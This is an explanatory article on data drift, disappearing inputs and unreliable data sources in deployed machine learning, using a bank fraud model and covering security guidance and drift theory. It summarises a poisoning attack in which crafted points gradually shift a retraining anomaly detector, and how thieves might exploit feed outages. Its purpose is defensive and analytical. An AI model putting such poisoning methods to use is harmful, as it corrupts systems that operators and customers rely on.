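# Data drift, disappearing inputs and untrustworthy data sources in deployed machine learning

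## What a deployed model takes in and how its inputs fail

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose internal settings a computer has calculated from past examples. Banks use such models to spot stolen cards, hospitals to estimate which patients will get worse, and shops to rank products. A model is deployed when people or software act on its outputs in live operation. A deployed model needs a continuing supply of new data, and its operator often controls only part of that supply.

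A deployed model's inputs can fail in three main ways. Data drift is any change over time in the mix of inputs the model receives. A disappearing input is one that stops arriving, arrives late, or is silently replaced by a default value. An untrustworthy source is unreliable, unsuited to the task, or open to alteration by others. All three can happen without an attacker, though security analysts, including the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, list them alongside deliberate tampering.

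### From a card payment to a decision

Suppose a bank uses a model to check every card payment for fraud. The model has three inputs: the payment amount, the distance between the shop and the cardholder's home, and a risk score for the merchant. The distance comes from a location feed (a data feed is any ongoing supply of data from a sensor, database, vendor or website). The bank buys the merchant score from a vendor.

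When someone buys a $400 camera with a card, the shop's terminal sends the bank the amount, the time, and identifiers for the card and the shop. The bank stores these as a row in a table. A program then joins the row to other tables. It looks up the shop's identifier in the vendor's file, copies the matching score into the row, and does the same with the location feed. Each value the model receives is called a feature, and the system that collects, joins and converts the data is called the pipeline.

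Some features have to be computed from raw data. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation*, a chapter of an online textbook, turns a few raw fields into 14 features. Some give the average number of frauds on a payment terminal over windows of 1, 7 and 30 days, with a seven-day delay. Such features can matter a great deal. In the handbook's *Real-world data*, the main fraud pattern in a very small model trained on real transactions was payments at a recently compromised terminal by customers who had made many purchases in the previous 24 hours.

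The model turns the features into one number. Real fraud models are more complicated, but a simple one with made-up weights shows the arithmetic:

z = −6 + 0.002 × amount + 0.003 × distance in km + 4 × merchant score

fraud score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts z into a fraud score between 0 and 1. If the camera shop is 1,200 km from the cardholder's home and has a merchant score of 0.5, z is 0.4 and the fraud score is 0.60. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes the usual way banks act on such scores, which is to approve the low ones, block the high ones, and send the cases in between to an analyst. If this bank approves payments that score 0.1 or below and blocks those that score 0.5 or above, it blocks the camera payment.

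Real pipelines have many more steps, any of which can introduce a fault, and often nobody has an overview of them. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run such systems in banking, e-commerce and industry. Participants in five of the groups had no systematic overview of how data flowed through their systems. One of these participants guessed that their bank had about a hundred times as many hand-written decision rules as models.

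### Training, live use and late labels

A model learns from examples with known outcomes, called labels, which here are "fraud" or "honest". In live use, it receives the features without the label. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system*, a bank learns the label only when a customer complains or an investigation ends. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who work at Mastercard, say this often takes one to six months. They call the wait a "blind period", during which a model can get worse without anyone noticing.

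Some labels never arrive. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was legitimate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from delay, because the model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. A bank can avoid this problem by letting a small random share of payments through regardless of score. One team in the focus groups did something like this, but others said regulation or the risk of losses ruled it out.

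In principle, the blind period can hide any number of errors. Deng's proof compares two imaginary worlds in which the bank has the same payments, scores and old labels. Every payment the bank approved automatically today is honest in one world and fraudulent in the other. The bank's records are identical in both, so no calculation on those records alone can put a ceiling on today's error rate. The example is deliberately extreme, since fraud rarely jumps that far overnight. A bank gets a usable guarantee if it assumes a limit on how fast the risk can change and keeps checking a random sample of decisions. But it has to choose that limit itself, because changes in the unlabelled scores do not reveal it.

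Training data can also differ from live data for more mundane reasons. Engineers call the resulting gap in performance training-serving skew. In the engineering guide *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich warns about tables whose contents change between training and use. Suppose the vendor raises a shop's risk score after a wave of fraud there. If the bank trains on today's version of the vendor's file, old payments at that shop carry the raised score, and the model learns to rely on information it won't have when it scores live payments. Zinkevich recommends saving the features exactly as the live model received them and training on those.

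### The three failures in the fraud model

The table follows single payments of $400 through the simple model above.

| What happens | Distance received | Merchant score received | Fraud score | Bank's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the card and all inputs are sound | 1,200 km | 0.5 | 0.60 | Blocks, rightly |
| The cardholder is on holiday | 1,200 km | 0.5 | 0.60 | Blocks, wrongly |
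| A thief uses the card while the location feed returns zero | 0 km | 0.5 | 0.04 | Approves, wrongly |
| A thief uses the card and the vendor underrates the shop | 1,200 km | 0.1 | 0.23 | Sends to an analyst |

Blocking one holidaymaker's payment is an ordinary mistake, but if customers in general start to travel more, the data drifts. Suppose the bank used to handle 1,000 distant payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent. Cheap flights raise the total to 4,000 while the number of frauds stays at 100. The mix of inputs has changed, which is data drift. The share of fraud among distant payments has also dropped, from 10% to 2.5%, so distance is weaker evidence of fraud than it was when the model learned its weights. This change in the relation between inputs and true outcomes is called concept drift.

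Data drift and concept drift often occur together, as they do here, but they don't have to. Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the features X, and concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome Y given the features. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that only data drift can be detected without labels. For example, thieves who copy the buying habits of honest customers can change P(Y|X) while leaving P(X) almost unchanged.

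The zero in the third row is worse than an obvious gap because zero is a valid distance, meaning that the customer is shopping at home. Some types of model cannot handle missing values, so engineers commonly replace them with a default such as zero. An Amazon paper, *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, warns that a badly chosen default can change a model's predictions unexpectedly. Values often go missing for trivial reasons. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists renamed columns, moved files, revoked credentials and expired certificates among the common reasons pipelines break.

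The vendor's score can fail without anything changing or going missing. For example, the vendor may have few records on small shops and give them all a low score. The file arrives on time, every value lies between 0 and 1, and this month's values look like last month's. A check that compares current inputs with past ones won't detect the problem, because the score was unreliable from the first day.

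Data poisoning is a separate problem, in which somebody deliberately alters data to change what a model learns. For example, a criminal gang poisons a bank's training data if it feeds the vendor false reports to get its own shop rated as safe, and the bank then trains on those ratings. An untrustworthy source can give the gang data it is able to alter, but such a source is a problem even when nobody is attacking it. Accidents can also affect training. If the bank retrains its model on months in which the location feed returned zero, the new model will learn to give distance little weight.

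### A changed world or a changed record

Suppose the average distance falls by half in a week. Customers may be staying at home, which is a change in the world, or the location feed may be returning zero for half of them, which is a pipeline fault. A pipeline fault is an error in how data are collected, joined or converted, so that the recorded values no longer match the world. The bank's chart of average distance could look the same in both cases, but a change in the world may require retraining the model, while a fault requires a repair.

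*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real changes in behaviour from recording faults by separating the true features X from the recorded features X*. Its example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. More subscribers will leave if they really listen less, but a failed join that fills their listening counts with zeros doesn't change how likely they are to leave. The fault can look like concept drift because many people with a recorded count of zero are now active listeners, so P(Y|X*) has changed although P(Y|X) has not.

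They also measured how far a wrong guess about the cause throws off an estimate of the model's accuracy. They simulated a change in behaviour and a join that failed for half of the rows, then estimated the model's F1 score without using the new labels. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases caught. A method that assumes the population changed was off by 0.01 when that was true and by 0.16 when the join had failed. A method that assumes only the recording changed was off by 0.05 after the failed join and by 0.41 after the change in behaviour. When both changes happened at once, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. This is one dataset with simulated faults, so the exact figures will not carry over to a bank, but the problem will, because you cannot tell from a shift in recorded features what caused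 it.

### Inputs that belong to someone else

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning systems build up their own form of technical debt through their data. Technical debt is a software engineering term for the later maintenance work created by doing something quickly now. A compiler can trace which pieces of code rely on others, but few comparable tools existed for tracing which models relied on which data.

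"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" calls an input an unstable data dependency if its behaviour changes over time, which easily happens when one team owns the input and another owns the model. Even an improvement to an input can make the model's decisions worse. Suppose the vendor's merchant scores have always been half of what they should be, and the model's weight of 4 compensates for that. A legitimate $400 purchase 100 km from home, at a shop scored 0.5, gets a fraud score of 0.05 and goes through. The vendor then corrects its error, and the shop's score becomes 1.0. The same purchase now gets 0.29 and goes to an analyst for review, along with many others like it.

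Sculley and colleagues suggested freezing a copy of such an input until someone has checked the new version, but acknowledged that the frozen copy may go stale. They also gave an example of a disappearing input. A shop changes its product numbers but keeps the old ones as a feature in the model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers while the model still relies on them for some products.

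The paper draws on experience and worked examples, and does not count how often these problems happen. The 2025 focus groups give it some support, since data integrity problems were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. Seven sessions cannot establish a rate for the industry either, but participants were still reporting these problems ten years after the paper.

### Why nobody notices

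The formula returns a fraud score between 0 and 1, on time, whether the distance is 0 or 1,200, and the software that receives the score keeps running. Traditional monitoring tracks measures such as response times and error rates, which stay normal. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls such cases silent failures, in which the software reports no error while the quality of its decisions falls.

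Input failures can last for months. Zinkevich reports that a table in Google's app store once went six months without being refreshed, and that refreshing it alone raised the app install rate by 2%. A team in one of the focus groups took a few months to notice that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data. Another team learned of an empty feature only because the model was handling fewer requests than usual. A participant in the same study said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool".

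*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examines 36 publicly documented AI incidents. Nineteen were silent, meaning that they set off no monitoring alert and people found them through audits, manual review or user complaints. Two of the four cases of model drift were silent, compared with none of the four infrastructure failures, but these groups are tiny. The sample also leaves out failures that nobody discovered, so the true share of silent failures is probably higher.

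In the fraud example, the direction of the error also affects how soon the bank notices it. When the model wrongly blocks holidaymakers, they ring the bank the same day. When the location feed returns zero, the model blocks fewer payments, so customers complain less and analysts have less work. The bank's first clear sign of trouble may be the fraud reports that arrive weeks or months later. A sudden drop in the share of blocked payments would be a clue, if someone is watching for drops as well as rises.

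Language models can fail just as quietly when they use retrieval, which means fetching outside documents when a question arrives to help answer it. A bank's customer assistant might fetch last year's list of fees, find no list at all, or pick up a guess from a forum post. The reply can be equally fluent in each case. Naveed and colleagues therefore want operators to measure the quality of the fetched documents separately from the quality of the writing. Otherwise, operators can't tell from a wrong answer about fees whether the list was missing, the search picked the wrong page, or the model misused a good one.

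## Why security analysts count these failures as security risks

Many security analysts list failures like the bank's three alongside sabotage, although none of the three needed an attacker and an engineer might classify them as data quality problems. The classification affects who has to deal with such failures and which tools they use.

The analysts' evidence is mostly risk analysis. They diagram a system, go through it part by part, and write down what could go wrong in each. This shows that people who know such systems find a failure plausible and can explain how it would happen, but not how often it happens or how much harm it does. A risk near the top of an expert's list may occur less often than one near the bottom.

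### The Berryville list

In January 2020 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), which studies machine learning security, published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020). The paper divides a generic machine learning system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and describes 78 risks. McGraw and colleagues write that they did the work mostly to organise their own thinking, and they don't assign probabilities or costs to the risks.

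Thirteen of the risks concern raw data, in which the analysts include live inputs as well as training data. One of these is trustworthiness, the risk that data sources are not trustworthy, suitable and reliable. Under this entry they ask both how an attacker might tamper with the data and "What happens if input drifts, changes, or disappears?", so it covers accidents as well as sabotage. A broader version of the entry, which also covers provenance (the record of where data came from and what was done to them), is sixth in their top ten.

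McGraw and colleagues want engineers to ask whether a sensor's expected input will always be available, and give the example of someone deliberately blinding the sensor. They count the arrival time of data as a risk because an attacker can easily slow a network down. They also ask what happens if a public source, or another team in the same company, recodes its data. They cite Sculley for this risk, though Sculley's argument about technical debt concerned maintenance and did not depend on an attacker.

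Their entry on feedback loops covers models whose outputs return as inputs. The example is Google Translate, which supposedly trained on web pages it had translated. They call this a rumour in one place and treat it as fact in another, so the entry is more useful for explaining the mechanism than as evidence that the incident happened.

McGraw and colleagues openly combine risks that come from an attacker's intentions with risks that appear "when engineers with good intentions screw things up". They justify this with the premise that "No system that is unreliable and fragile can be secure." Taken literally, the premise is too strong, because a model that recommends songs may fail every other day without giving anyone a reason to attack it. It needs an argument for how fragility helps an attacker, or why the attacker doesn't matter.

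BIML kept this approach in its January 2024 analysis of large language models, which adapts the original list and describes 81 risks.

### The assumption that data stay the same

The trustworthiness entry cites a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that worked on spam filters and intrusion detectors, which are programs that look for break-ins in network traffic. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, start from the way a model learns. Given past examples with features xᵢ and labels yᵢ, training picks the function f with the smallest total error:

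f* = the f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong one prediction is. A small error on old emails is useful only if new emails come from the same distribution, an assumption that statisticians call stationarity.

In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) write P_T for the distribution of the training data and P_E for the distribution of the data the model receives later. Stationarity means that P_T = P_E. An attacker can break this equality by poisoning the training data, which changes P_T, or by disguising spam to get past a trained filter, which changes P_E. But P_E also changes when honest people change their habits, and the paper acknowledges that real data sources often aren't stationary even without an attack. The paper calls making learning work when the stationarity assumption fails "the crux of the secure learning problem".

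Drift and poisoning were grouped together because both break the assumption that justified trusting the model. That alone doesn't make both of them security problems, because the assumption can also fail without an attacker. The Berkeley group's model is a game between a defender and an attacker who chooses the data, and McGraw and colleagues extended the idea beyond that game.

### The guidance of May 2025

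Five years after the Berryville list, government agencies adopted a similar grouping. *AI Data Security* (2025) covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. It is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in daily operations, including defence contractors, federal agencies and the owners of critical infrastructure.

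The agencies call drift "a natural and expected occurrence" and tell operators to distinguish it from poisoning, which is an attack. They offer a rule of thumb for telling the two apart, based on how fast the change is. They assign drift only to the last two of the six stages of a system's life, when people are using and monitoring it, and supply chain risks to all six. They include drift because small losses of accuracy, if nobody deals with them, can become large and hard to correct.

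The agencies also define drift more broadly than usual. They include an upstream change of units from miles to kilometres, which is really a pipeline fault. If the bank's location feed switched from kilometres to miles, the distance for the $400 camera payment would fall from 1,200 to about 746 and the fraud score from 0.60 to 0.28, so the bank would send the payment to an analyst instead of blocking it. The agencies' other examples are a new type of malware that an antivirus model wasn't trained on, and a company merger that creates new patterns of data access, which a model might wrongly flag as an intrusion.

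The other two areas also cover accidents. The agencies note that data from a third party may be wrong "either unintentionally or through malicious intent". Their chapter on maliciously modified data includes duplicate records and missing dataset descriptions, both of which can occur without malice. The agencies don't list feeds that stop as a separate area.

This scope does not quite fit the agencies' definition of data security, which they take from a US intelligence glossary. The glossary defines it as protecting data from *unauthorised* access, modification or destruction. That excludes a customer who travels more, because the customer hasn't modified any data, and a vendor that changes its own units, because it is authorised to do so. The glossary's definition of data integrity fits better. It concerns how far people can trust data, given their origin and their agreement with the rules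 that should hold between them, and whether anything has changed them unexpectedly on the way.

Six agencies signed the guidance, which shows that security officials take the wide view of security risk seriously. The guidance contains no count of drift incidents, though, and the signatures aren't evidence of how common or costly drift is.

### Integrity and availability without an attacker

Security specialists traditionally try to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Data have integrity if they are correct and nobody has altered them improperly, and they are available if they arrive when someone needs them. One argument for counting these failures as security risks is that losing integrity or availability is a security failure whatever the cause. If a bank's fraud model approves a thief's camera purchase because its location feed returns zero, the bank loses the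 same $400 whether a criminal cut the connection or a certificate expired.

Classifying failures as losses of integrity or availability works well for disappearing inputs and pipeline faults. It also covers a vendor's wrong score if integrity includes being correct. It doesn't work for ordinary data drift. When more customers travel abroad because flights are cheap, every distance in the bank's records is still accurate and arrives on time. The data have kept their integrity and availability, and only the model's weights are out of date. An analyst can say that the model's *decisions* have lost integrity, but by that standard any wrong prediction is a security failure, including those the model made on the day it was deployed.

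The Berkeley papers also define integrity and availability more narrowly. For Barreno and colleagues, the integrity goal is to stop attackers from reaching a system's assets, and the availability goal is to stop them from interfering with normal operation. Both definitions assume an attacker, so they would have to be changed to cover accidents.

### Accidents that an attacker can use

A more persuasive argument is that an accident can create a weakness that attackers can exploit. If the location feed is returning zero, a gang with stolen cards can notice that distant purchases have started to go through, even without knowing why, and buy as much as it can before the bank repairs the fault. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that even a plain refusal such as "Request denied" helps an attacker map what a system accepts.

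One of the ten security principles that McGraw and colleagues adapt to machine learning is to "fail securely". They argue that complex systems will fail, and that the problem is systems that become insecure when they do. The bank's default of zero is a bad choice by this standard because zero is the distance that helps a thief most. If the bank instead had an analyst review every payment with a missing distance, the same outage would take up staff time and annoy some customers, but the thief would gain much less.

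An attacker may also cause the failure. Someone who knows that a model copes badly with noise, late data or a blinded sensor can cause any of these problems deliberately. Frequent accidental failures make such an attack harder to notice. McGraw and colleagues warn that people ignore a system that raises too many alarms. If the location feed breaks every week, staff are unlikely to look closely the one time somebody breaks it on purpose.

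Drift creates another opening for attackers because the usual response to it is retraining. Barreno and colleagues mathematically analyzed a simple detector that computes the average of its past data, treats everything within a fixed distance R of that average as normal, and raises an alarm about the rest. It regularly retrains on the data it has accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept a point far outside the boundary can send points that lie on the boundary in the direction of that target. The detector accepts them, and retraining shifts the average and the boundary toward the target.

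In their model, the total number of attack points after round i is Mᵢ, and after T rounds of retraining the average has moved by

D = T − (M₁/M₂ + M₂/M₃ + … + M_(T−1)/M_T)

where D is measured in units of R. Suppose the attacker wants to move the average by three radii. In four rounds this takes 27 points, sent in batches of 1, 2, 6 and 18. An attacker who can wait for eleven rounds needs only 11 points, one per round. Patience makes the attack cheaper, and the slow version also looks more like natural drift.

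These numbers probably make the attack look easier than it would be in practice, because the attacker supplies all of the data in this version of the model. If the detector starts with N honest points, the attacker needs at least N(e^D − 1) points, which is about 19,000 for 1,000 honest points and three radii. Fresh honest data in every round would probably make the attack harder still. The paper presents the detector as an illustration, and few real systems are this naive. But the example shows that an operator who retrains automatically to keep up with drift gives outsiders some influence over the model.

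The mechanism is sound, but its importance in practice depends on how often attackers notice accidental weaknesses and exploit them before they are repaired. Neither the Berryville analysis nor the Berkeley papers count such cases.

### Shared controls

It is also practical to treat these failures as security risks, because many of the same measures protect against both accidents and attacks. The table combines recommendations from McGraw and colleagues and from the NSA and its partners. A hash, in the fourth row, is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file is changed.

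| Measure | Use against accidents | Use against attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on units, ranges and outliers | Catch a feed that switches from kilometres to miles | Catch crude tampering |
| Several sensors of different kinds | Cover for one that breaks | Force an attacker to fool more than one |
| Records of where data came from | Trace an error to its source | Trace altered data to their source |
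| Hashes and digital signatures | Reveal damage in storage or transit | Reveal changes made after signing |
| Monitoring of inputs and outputs | Reveals drift | Reveals sudden manipulation |
| Combining several models | Softens the effect of drift | Limits the damage if poisoned data reach only some of them |

If a bank adopts these measures for either security or data reliability, they will partly serve the other purpose too. This is a good reason for the security team and the data engineers to share a budget, or at least to coordinate.

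The overlap is only partial. A valid signature proves that the vendor's file is the one the vendor sent, but the file will still contain the wrong score if the vendor rated small shops low for lack of records. The agencies' ten general practices also include encryption and secure deletion, which don't help a bank whose customers have started to travel more.

Sometimes the two purposes pull in opposite directions. A model that follows new data closely copes better with drift, but it is also easier to poison. Barreno and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between flexibility and constraint. In their version of the training formula, a penalty on complicated functions makes the model depend less on the exact data:

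f* = the f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f)

J(f) is larger for more complicated functions, and the operator chooses λ. A high λ limits how much an attacker can shape the model, but it also limits how much legitimate new data can. An operator who worries only about drift will want a lower λ than one who worries only about poisoning. Someone has to weigh the two dangers together, and that is a better argument for joint responsibility than the shared measures are.

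### The case for a narrower definition

Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that "security is concerned with protecting assets from attackers". On this view, a security analysis begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Drift caused by a change in holiday habits has no attacker, so a threat model for it would be empty.

The difference matters because an attacker chooses when and where to strike. Suppose the bank has two location feeds that each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other. Both will be down about 0.01% of the time, and the bank may reasonably accept that. But the calculation doesn't hold against someone who can disable both feeds on the day he uses the stolen cards. Security specialists therefore have to plan for the worst case and can't work with averages as reliability engineers do. Barreno and colleagues follow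 their field's custom of erring toward overestimating what an attacker can do. A bank that planned for the worst case with every shift in its customers' habits would spend a lot of money on mild problems.

A wide definition of security risk can also make it unclear who should fix a failure. A security team can revoke a stolen password, but it usually can't retrain a fraud model, and it can't control how customers behave. If every drift alarm goes to that team, it will spend time on alarms it can't act on and may start to ignore the ones it can. If the vendor has made an honest mistake, the bank may search for an intruder instead of calling the vendor.

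Long lists that mix different kinds of risk also make it harder to set priorities. *Threat Model Thursday*, a security practitioner's review of the Berryville analysis on the Shostack + Friends Blog, welcomed the analysis as an important step but found that its 78 risks varied widely. Some are actions attackers could take, some are possible failures, and some are the effects of failures. The reviewer thought it odd to list input tampering under "trustworthiness", and said overlapping entries made the list feel redundant. He called these problems challenges, "not fatal flaws", and suggested testing whether the intended readers could use the document.

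Defenders of the wide view can reply that the cause of a failure is often unknown when it is detected. If the bank sorts incidents into security and reliability before investigating, it may send an attack to the wrong team. In fraud detection the two categories also overlap, because thieves who learn to imitate honest customers deliberately cause concept drift without touching the bank's data.

The case for counting these failures as security risks is strongest for inputs that an outsider can alter or interrupt, because an accidental failure there reveals a weakness that an attacker could also use. It is weakest for drift in accurate data about honest people, where calling the problem "security" does little more than involve a second team. A list can include both kinds of risk without much confusion if each entry states whether the failure requires an attacker and who has to fix it.

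### Where NIST and the EU draw the line

The US government hasn't settled on one scope. Two months before the joint guidance appeared, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a catalogue that covers only attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that design flaws can cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", but excludes them. It classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An expired certificate involves no attacker, so the last three criteria wouldn't apply to it, and the exclusion is sensible for a catalogue of attacks.

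The catalogue leaves open whether AI security includes considerations beyond adversarial machine learning and ordinary cybersecurity. It also describes detecting inputs unlike the training data as an important challenge in the field. Drift produces such inputs too, so even specialists who study only attackers need some of the tools that engineers use against drift.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both accidental faults and attacks, but treats them as separate duties. It applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes certain sensitive uses and the safety components of some products. Its fourth paragraph, as worded in *AI Act Documents*, requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that occur in the system or its environment. The European Commission's *Article 15*, an official summary without legal force, lists this requirement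 separately from cybersecurity, which covers attacks such as data poisoning. A data feed that fails by accident would seem to fall under resilience, and one that a criminal has altered under cybersecurity.

Whether a failure counts as a security risk therefore matters less to the maker of a high-risk system than it does in the security debate, because the law requires protection against both kinds of failure. The distinction may still cause trouble when nobody knows why an input went wrong. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identified legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

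Article 15 does not bind these makers yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the law, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management.

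## Theory: how changed, missing and bad inputs raise a model's error

A model's error rate is an average over all the cases it handles. It depends on how often each kind of case comes up and on how often the model gets that kind wrong. Probability theory splits the data in a similar way:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

As before, P(X) is the mix of cases and P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome in a given case. If r(x) is the share of cases with features x that a fixed model gets wrong, then

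total error = Σ P(x) × r(x)

Data drift changes the weights P(x). Concept drift changes r(x), because the model keeps giving the same answer while the right answer changes.

### A changed mix and a changed relation

Suppose a bank's fraud model is wrong about 5% of payments by long-standing customers and 20% of payments by new customers, whose habits are harder to predict. If long-standing customers make 90% of the payments, the total error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. An advertising campaign then brings in so many new customers that each group makes half of the payments. The total error rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%, although neither the model nor its error rate in each group has changed.

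Drift can also lower the error, which would fall to 5% if all the new customers left. If the error within each group stays the same, no mix of the two groups can raise the total error above 20%. A drift detector measures the change in P(X) but not r(x), so the size of a drift is a poor guide to its harm.

Concept drift has no such limit. Suppose the mix stays at 90/10, but thieves learn to imitate long-standing customers and the error in group A rises from 5% to 12%. The total error is then 12.8%, almost the same as after the advertising campaign.

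To find out how much each kind of change contributed, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the old and new data on a shared mix S, which gives the most weight to cases that are common in both. If P is the old mix, Q the new one, and r_P and r_Q the old and new error rates for each kind of case, then

rise in error = (E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q])

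where E_S means the average over the mix S. Only the middle term reflects a changed relation between features and outcomes. The terms on either side reflect the changed mix.

Suppose the campaign changes the mix of groups A and B to 50/50, while thieves raise the error in group A from 5% to 8%. The total error rises by 7.5 points, from 6.5% to 14%. The shared mix is about 79% group A and 21% group B. The first and third terms are 1.6 and 3.5 points, so the changed mix accounts for 5.1 points of the rise. The second term, 2.4 points, is due to the thieves.

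The remedy depends on which term is large. Cai and colleagues describe a model that predicts who has a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland simply has more of the kinds of people whose employment the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, retraining on the West Virginia data with more weight on those people may be enough. If similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, the model may need new labels from Maryland or additional features.

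The method needs labels from both periods, so a bank could use it only after its fraud reports had come in. It also uses features as recorded, so a location feed that returns false zeros can show up in the middle term and look like a change in thieves' behavior.

### A ceiling on the damage

There is a limit to how much harm a small change in the data can do. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a fixed model and a loss between 0 and 1,

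|new error − old error| ≤ total variation distance between old and new data

*The Likelihood Encoder for Lossy Source Compression* (2014) states this for any bounded quantity, and *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) uses the same step to compare the lowest achievable losses under two distributions. A distance of 0.1 means that 10% of the probability has moved from some cases to others. At worst, the model was right about all the cases that became rarer and is wrong about all those that became more common, which adds 10 percentage points to its error rate.

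If a fault corrupts 10% of the payment rows a model receives, the other 90% are unchanged, so the distance is at most 0.1 and an error of 6.5% can rise to at most 16.5%. It reaches 16.5% only if the model would have got every corrupted row right without the fault and gets every one wrong with it. If the fault hits rows at random, the model would already have got some of them wrong, so the worst case is 0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 100% = 15.85%.

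The bound is often loose. In the advertising example, group B's share rose by 40 points, so the distance is 0.4 and the bound allows the error to rise by 40 points, when it actually rose by 6. A bank that knows its model's error is always between 5% and 20% can get a tighter bound by multiplying the distance by the width of that range. This gives 0.4 × 0.15, or 6 points, which is exactly the actual rise. But the bank needs labels to know the range, and has to assume that the range still holds.

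The bound is useless when a fault changes every row. Suppose all amounts used to be whole dollars and a conversion error adds one cent to each. The old and new data then have no amounts in common, so the distance between them is 1 and the bound allows any error, even though the fraud scores barely change.

A fault can also do serious harm while barely changing the average error rate. If one payment in 500 is fraudulent, a fault that lets every fraud through adds at most 0.2 percentage points. It makes more sense for a bank to measure the money lost. If a wrong decision can cost up to $10,000, then by the same bound, a fault in 10% of rows costs at most $1,000 per payment on average.

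### Faults in the training data

The ceiling holds only for a fixed model. Corrupted rows in the training data change the model, even if the live data are flawless.

A bank might block any payment larger than three times the average past payment. If the average is $50, the cutoff is $150. The bank then recalculates the average from records in which 10% of the amounts are in cents by mistake, so that $50 appears as 5,000. The average becomes 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $5,000 = $545, and the cutoff rises to $1,635. The live payments have not changed, so the total variation distance between old and new live data is zero, but the rule now allows a $1,600 fraud that it would have blocked before.

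Limiting this kind of damage requires an assumption about the training method, such as uniform stability, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes. A method has stability β if deleting any single training row changes the loss on any case by at most β. Corrupting a row is equivalent to deleting it and adding another, so k corrupted rows change the loss by at most 2kβ. If β is 1/10,000 for a training set of 10,000 rows, corrupting 10% of them can change the loss by up to 0.2, twice the limit for corrupting the same share of live rows. The rule based on average payments has no useful β, because a single extreme payment can move its cutoff by any amount.

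### A bound with a term nobody can measure

Total variation distance has a practical drawback too: nobody can estimate it accurately from a limited sample if the distributions can take any form. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced it with a distance that counts only differences that matter to a given family of models, such as all the models that weigh the same three features. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family satisfies

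new error ≤ old error + ½D + 4√((2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ

- The old error is the model's error on data like its training data. The bank can estimate it from old labels.
- D measures how different the old and new inputs look to this family. Take two models from the family and find how often they disagree on the old inputs and on the new ones. Half of D is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair produces. It needs no labels, and engineers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell old rows from new ones.
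- The square root allows for chance in the samples. Here m is the number of unlabelled rows from each period, and V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family is.
- λ is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that any single model in the family could achieve. Measuring it takes labels from the new period, which are exactly what the bank lacks.

λ covers the failures a bank most needs to know about. Suppose thieves change their methods so that the right answer reverses for 30% of payments, while the features look the same as ever. Any model is wrong about each of those payments either before or after the change, so λ is at least 0.30. The old error and D, which the bank can estimate, do not move.

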